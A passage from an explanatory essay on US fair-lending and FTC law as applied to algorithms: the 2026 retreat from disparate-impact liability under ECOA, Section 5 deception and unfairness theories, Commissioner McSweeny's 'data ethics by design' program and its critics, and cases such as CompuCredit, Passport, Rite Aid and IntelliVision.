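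Ferguson nevertheless voted for the ECOA count against Coulter, because courts had accepted disparate impact under ECOA and the Commission had unanimously used it before. He promised to keep an open mind. In June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, concluded that ECOA covers only intentional discrimination. By August 2026, Ferguson, as chairman, was saying that the Commission "never had authority" to impose disparate-impact liability.

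Civil rights groups respond by citing ECOA's history. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC) argues that Congress modeled the law on *Griggs v. Duke Power*, the 1971 decision in which the Supreme Court applied an effects test to employment. A Senate report on the 1976 amendments said courts could consider the effects of a lender's practices. Regulators from both parties then read the law that way for decades, and Congress amended it several times without objecting. The Democratic majority in the Coulter case added that some of ECOA's exceptions make sense only if a neutral policy can violate it.

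The FTC answers that the key wording dates from 1974, so a Senate report written two years later is weak evidence of what the wording meant. This argument is more convincing for sex and marital status than for race, which the 1974 act did not cover. Congress added race in 1976, in the same amendments that the report explained, and reenacted the key wording at the same time.

On the text alone, Ferguson has the stronger argument. Even Winnie Taylor, a legal scholar who supports disparate-impact claims under ECOA, concedes that the reasoning in *Inclusive Communities* does not support them. But the Office of Legal Counsel found that no court had yet applied the *Inclusive Communities* test to ECOA, so the question is still open.

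The Commission also objected on constitutional grounds, arguing that almost every policy affects groups differently and that businesses can protect themselves only by balancing outcomes by race, which it considers to be discrimination itself. It drew heavily on separate opinions by Justices Scalia, Thomas and Alito, including dissents in *Inclusive Communities*, where the majority upheld disparate-impact liability with limits. In the invented example, switching models gives group B 40 more approvals and group A 10 fewer. If the lender switches because of those figures, the Commission would say that race drove the decision. Defenders of disparate impact can answer that the new model applies the same criteria to every applicant, predicts just as well and sets no quota.

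Where lenders have no record of applicants' race, investigators often estimate it from surnames and addresses. The Commission cited criticism that this method has high error rates for minorities. That criticism is a reason for caution at the first step, though it doesn't apply where applicants' race is known.

### What courts, private plaintiffs and states can still do

The FTC's policy statement sets out which cases the agency will bring to court. By its own terms, it does not bind the public or even the FTC, and it does not preempt other federal, state or local laws. A later Commission could withdraw it. The FTC says it will keep bringing disparate-treatment cases under ECOA, and the statement does not change FCRA.

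Private plaintiffs can still bring a disparate-impact claim under ECOA, but they now have to persuade a judge that the Bureau has misread the statute. The Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright* helps them, because courts no longer have to defer to an agency's interpretation. Ferguson had used the same decision to dismiss the earlier regulations that favored disparate impact.

For mortgages and other home-related loans, the Fair Housing Act offers plaintiffs a safer route. The housing department proposed in January 2026 to repeal its own disparate-impact regulation, but it cannot undo the Supreme Court's reading of the statute. The act does not cover car loans, credit cards and most personal loans, so those borrowers depend more on state law. According to the NCLC, every state except Mississippi has a statute on credit discrimination, though not all clearly cover disparate impact.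 New York's financial regulator has reminded lenders that New York's law may cover it. In the Massachusetts Attorney General's *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections*, 14 state attorneys general maintain that disparate-impact protections remain enforceable and that federal agencies cannot rewrite laws passed by Congress.

The National Fair Housing Alliance has also challenged the Bureau's rule, asking a federal court in Washington to vacate it and arguing that it conflicts with ECOA and that the Bureau did not properly answer the comments. Rouzer (2026) reported in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* that the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed a second suit on 29 October 2026, with the NCLC among their lawyers. A ruling for the plaintiffs in either case could restore the effects test to Regulation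 B, but it would not oblige the FTC to bring cases under that test.

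## Section 5 and the testing McSweeny asked of companies

FCRA and ECOA don't apply to much of commerce. A retailer that sets online prices by location sells no consumer reports and may make no loans, and the same is true of a coaching service whose ads reach mostly men. Section 5 applies to both, though not to banks or airlines. But it contains no provision on discrimination, so the FTC has to show that a company misled people or treated them unfairly.

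### Deception and the CompuCredit case

A company deceives consumers under Section 5 if its statements or omissions are likely to mislead a reasonable person on a point that matters. In June 2008 the FTC sued CompuCredit, a credit card marketer. According to the complaint, the company promoted its card for cash advances without telling customers that a behavioral scoring model would cut their credit lines if they took one. The model also penalized people for using the card at bars, pawn shops and massage parlors, or to pay for marriage counseling. Hirsch (2015), in the law review article *That's Unfair! Or is it?*, reports that it also penalized charges for psychotherapy, billiards and tire retreading.

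The settlement barred CompuCredit from misrepresenting its cards, including how much credit was available. It's a useful precedent against secret scores, but if CompuCredit had told customers plainly that paying a marriage counselor would lower their limit, the FTC would have had no deception claim on that point. Customers who knew could have paid the counselor in cash. Disclosure helps far less when a customer's zip code counts against her, since she can't easily move.

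### Unfairness, from fraud to discrimination

The FTC can challenge a practice as unfair even if the company has been open about it. The statute sets three conditions:

1. The practice causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury to consumers.
2. Consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury.
3. Benefits to consumers or to competition do not outweigh it.

In two of the cases described in its 2016 report, the FTC alleged that companies had sold data to criminals. Sequoia One allegedly sold the details of payday loan applicants, including Social Security and bank account numbers, to buyers that weren't lenders. One buyer used them to take millions of dollars from people's accounts. ChoicePoint allegedly sold the personal information of more than 163,000 people to identity thieves who posed as legitimate customers, despite obvious warning signs. A seller could violate Section 5 without committing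 the theft itself if it knew, or had reason to know, what the buyer would do.

The Commission then extended this reasoning to discrimination, more firmly in some parts of the report than in others. In the executive summary, it told companies that they "must not" sell analytics to customers they know, or have reason to know, will use them for fraudulent or discriminatory purposes. In the body, it kept "must not" for fraud but wrote that Section 5 "may also apply" to discrimination in similar circumstances, citing only its own data broker study and no discrimination case. In the compliance checklist, it again told companies not to sell if they know a customer has a discriminatory purpose. The body is the better guide to the law at the time, and the executive summary and checklist are better read as advice.

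Even the firm version would cover only part of what worried McSweeny. It applies to a data broker that sells a score to a landlord who wants to keep out Black tenants, but not to a broker whose customer has no such purpose and uses a score that happens to keep them out.

At Brookings, McSweeny said she would "leave the door open" to bringing cases over disparate impacts from algorithms, but added that they would be "incredibly fact-specific" and that the agency would have to proceed very carefully. She didn't say which law she had in mind, so the remark isn't evidence that she considered discrimination an unfair practice under Section 5. She put more emphasis on what companies could do themselves, because they were in the best position to test their algorithms and stop a disparate impact as it arose.

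### From responsibility by design to data ethics by design

The FTC had for years promoted "privacy by design" and "security by design", which meant considering both from the start of product development instead of after a complaint. McSweeny proposed to treat fairness the same way, first as "responsibility by design" and then as "data ethics by design". Put together from her speeches and interviews, the program has five parts:

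1. Test the results. A company has to examine what comes out of an algorithm as well as the formula.
2. Track the results after launch and correct any harm. The ads for arrest records suggest why one test isn't enough, since users' clicks may have skewed them while the system was running.
3. Consult the communities that companies usually leave out of product development. Someone from a Boston neighborhood that depends on buses might have spotted the flaw in Street Bump before its release.
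4. Disclose something about the method. At TecNation McSweeny asked for only "a modicum of transparency" in how companies use data.
5. Employ people who can explain the system. MeriTalk reported that she wanted this so that others could check the system for biased results.

In *Keynote Remarks of Commissioner Terrell McSweeny*, McSweeny (2016) also warned a marketing law conference that even neutral-looking targeting could exclude underserved groups.

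In the law review version of her New York Law School speech, McSweeny listed seven requirements without defining them: transparency, choice, explainability, testing, data quality, compliance, and remediation or mitigation when necessary. She suggested that the FTC hold a discussion with industry about data governance and, ultimately, ethics by design.

Security by design had stronger backing than data ethics by design, because a company that skipped security testing risked a lawsuit. When the FTC sued the home router maker ASUS, it alleged that the company's failure to test its routers before launch had contributed to several breaches and was an unfair and deceptive practice. McSweeny described the case in the same speech as data ethics by design, but she didn't argue that failing to test an algorithm for discrimination might also be unfair. That argument would have been the natural next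 step. Without it, her program depended on companies' goodwill, except where FCRA or ECOA already applied.

She also endorsed civil rights principles that the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, a coalition of advocacy groups, had issued in 2014. The coalition wanted audits to limit the risk of profiling and discrimination, and human oversight of computerized decisions, especially in employment, credit, education and health. McSweeny called these "necessary safeguards" for government and industry in 2015 and "necessary goals" a year later. Human oversight is hard to make work because it helps only if the reviewer is willing to overrule the software, and McSweeny herself cautioned that people overestimate how accurate algorithms are.

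McSweeny thought government needed to change as well. The FTC had just created an Office of Technology Research and Investigation, and she hoped it would expand its work uncovering harms from algorithms. At Brookings she described herself as a lawyer who didn't code and relied on technical staff to explain how a product or a hack worked. She thought antitrust law was usually the wrong tool for privacy concerns, and she wanted Congress to pass a general privacy law, a law on data security and breach notification, and a law on data brokers. These laws could give people more control over their data, but nothing in her brief requests would have required companies to test for discrimination.

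### What McSweeny left open

A company that wanted to follow this advice would first have to decide what to measure. Suppose 500 people from each of two groups apply for loans, and 400 in group A and 300 in group B would repay. A perfect model approves exactly those 700 people, which is 80 percent of group A and 60 percent of group B. To approve 70 percent of each group, the lender would have to refuse 50 reliable applicants from group A and lend to 50 people from group B who will default. The perfect model therefore fails a test that compares overall approval rates but passes one that compares approval rates among applicants who would repay. McSweeny didn't say which test she meant. Her references to "disparate impacts" suggest starting with outcomes for each group, but a gap in outcomes doesn't settle a legal claim, because the lender can still justify it.

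McSweeny also gave no threshold for how large a difference between groups must be before a company should correct it. Statistical significance isn't enough to set one, because it depends on how many people apply. If a lender approves 60 percent of one group and 58 percent of another, with 500 applicants in each, the gap is about 0.6 standard errors and could easily be chance. With 50,000 in each group, the same gap is more than six standard errors. A large lender that tests carefully will almost always find some statistically significant difference, so it needs another way to decide which differences are worth correcting.

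McSweeny also did not say who should see the test results. The modicum of transparency she called for covered data uses and methods, and she endorsed audits without saying whether auditors should be independent or report to anyone outside the company. Who sees the results matters because a company that tests its own model may create evidence against itself. If it finds a disparity and a fairer alternative but changes nothing, a plaintiff can use both findings in a disparate-impact claim. A company whose lawyers worry about this may prefer not to test at all.

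By 2026 correcting the problem carried a risk too, given the FTC's objection to lenders that switch models because of a racial gap.

### New's criticism

Joshua New responded to the 2015 speech in *To Secure Social Benefits, Big Data Needs New Thinking*, written for the Center for Data Innovation. He agreed that companies should look for discriminatory results but complained that McSweeny had asked only them for new thinking. He argued that regulators could also do harm if well-meant rules blocked useful applications of data.

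New's first example was pricing. McSweeny had cited the Northeastern study of online prices as a sign of possible harm. New answered that charging people different prices can benefit both companies and consumers, and that a ban would stop companies from offering lower prices to people who otherwise couldn't afford to buy. The Center for Data Innovation (2018) later argued more explicitly that poorer customers are more sensitive to price, so a seller that adjusts prices to each customer has reason to charge them less. That argument fails if those customers have to accept the seller's price because they live far from any competing store, which was the worry about Staples.

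New's other example was data minimization, the practice of limiting the data companies collect and keep. The FTC had supported it in a report on connected devices, but New thought it would prevent socially useful discoveries.

McSweeny had already addressed part of this in her speech. She spent most of it on benefits, from water sensors in drought-stricken California to an FTC contest that produced a service blocking more than 36 million robocalls. She asked companies to assess harmful or discriminatory consequences and mitigate any that appeared. A discount that reached poorer customers would pass that test, and she didn't propose banning price differences. She also left data collection for another day, so New's point about minimization was aimed more at the Commission than at her speech.

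New did find a real weakness in McSweeny's argument about pricing, because she offered unequal prices as a warning without showing who paid more. Data minimization is also a bigger problem for her program than he noticed. A company that holds no data on its customers' race can't directly check whether its algorithm disadvantages Black customers. It has to collect or estimate sensitive information to run the test she wanted. She called for both privacy and testing but didn't discuss how to reconcile them.

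### Discrimination as an unfair practice

Hirsch, writing before the 2016 report, thought the unfairness test was well suited to big data because it requires the FTC to weigh harms against benefits. He imagined a lender that predicts who is likely to have a heart attack and refuses them loans. These people aren't a protected class, since a risk of illness doesn't count as a disability under the Americans with Disabilities Act. Being refused a loan is a substantial injury, and they can't reasonably avoid it because few people know what companies infer about them. The FTC would then have to decide whether the benefits, such as cheaper credit for everyone else, outweigh the harm.

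That is hard to settle because the statute doesn't put a value on a refused loan. Suppose the lender refuses 1,000 people, 900 of whom would have repaid, and avoids $300,000 in losses. If a loan was worth $500 to each of those 900, the injury comes to $450,000 and the practice looks unfair. If it was worth $200 to each, the injury comes to $180,000 and the practice passes.

Hirsch proposed looking to "established public policies", which the FTC may consider as evidence but not as the primary basis for its decision. He listed FCRA, ECOA, the Fair Housing Act and the law against genetic discrimination, among others. This would make the weighing less subjective, but a critic can cite the same statutes to argue that Congress chose which traits to protect and in which markets, and that the FTC has no business adding more.

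Congress insisted on these limits because the FTC had used its unfairness power so aggressively in the 1970s that Congress at one point withheld its funding and forced it to close for several days. The agency narrowed its own definition of unfairness in 1980, and Congress wrote the three conditions into law in 1994. The FTC later revived the power for data security cases, including one against the Wyndham hotel company, whose systems hackers had entered three times. A federal appeals court upheld that use of unfairness in August 2015. The ruling helped the broader theory only indirectly, because stolen card numbers are a much more familiar kind of injury than a biased score.

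After McSweeny left, the theory gained support inside the agency. In a 2019 speech posted on the FTC's website, Slaughter said the agency's concern should extend from privacy to "data abuse," and she went on to argue for using unfairness against discriminatory algorithms. In 2020 the director of the Bureau of Consumer Protection advised companies to be transparent, explain their decisions, make them fair and use sound data and models, as summarized in Kelley Drye's *FTC Guidance on AI*. His advice overlaps with McSweeny's list, but the overlap doesn't show that he took it from her. In April 2021, when Slaughter was acting chairwoman, the FTC went further, telling businesses in a blog post that selling or using a racially biased algorithm could violate Section 5.

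Andrew Selbst and Solon Barocas, whose earlier work the FTC had cited in 2016, argued that unfairness could also fill gaps in discrimination law. That law mostly applies to the employer or lender that makes the decision, but the company that built the software may have made the choices that matter. The FTC can use Section 5 against the software company directly.

The FTC used this theory in an October 2022 complaint against Passport, a group of car dealers in the Washington area. It alleged that Passport charged Black and Latino customers more than white customers, and that this violated ECOA and was also an unfair practice. Passport settled, so no court ruled on the unfairness count. Republican commissioners dissented from that count, arguing that Congress had addressed discrimination in specific statutes and that Section 5 was not one of them. Ferguson took the same position in the Coulter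 case two years later. Holyoak (2024), another Republican commissioner, complained more generally that the agency was acting "outside the bounds authorized by Congress", though her first example was a rule on health data.

A federal court in Texas had accepted a similar objection in September 2023, when it ruled that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau could not treat discrimination as an unfair practice without clearer authority from Congress. The Bureau's statute defines unfairness in nearly the same words as the FTC's, so the decision is a serious obstacle to treating discrimination as unfair under Section 5, although it doesn't bind courts elsewhere.

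The case closest to McSweeny's concerns involved Rite Aid, a drugstore chain. Nguyen (2024), then the FTC's chief technology officer, pointed to the order banning the company from using facial recognition after its system allegedly misidentified shoppers as shoplifters, particularly women and people of color. Unlike Passport, the case concerned software and a company's failure to check it. Its legal basis is also stronger, because a false accusation injures a shopper whatever her race. The FTC could bring the same kind of case without claiming that discrimination is unfair in itself.

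The agency has since turned away from the theory. In *Update on the FTC’s Privacy Program Under Trump/Ferguson*, Freeman and Bowling (2025) told clients that Ferguson's FTC had withdrawn much of the Biden-era guidance on its business blog. The August 2026 policy statement covers Section 5 as well as ECOA, and its title refers to "unfair discrimination" claims. Christopher Mufarrige, the director of consumer protection, told The Record that he was "not trying to write rules to remake the economy". According to *FTC Bureau of Consumer Protection Director on Privacy Rules and AI Regulation*, Mondaq's summary of his October 2025 remarks, his targets are people who use AI for fraud or make false claims about AI products.

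False claims can include claims about fairness. In December 2024 the FTC alleged that IntelliVision lacked adequate support for advertising its facial recognition software as free of racial and gender bias, and all five commissioners, including Ferguson, voted for the case. The FTC can therefore still act against a company that falsely says it has tested its algorithm for bias, but a company that never tests and makes no promises has much less to fear from the agency.
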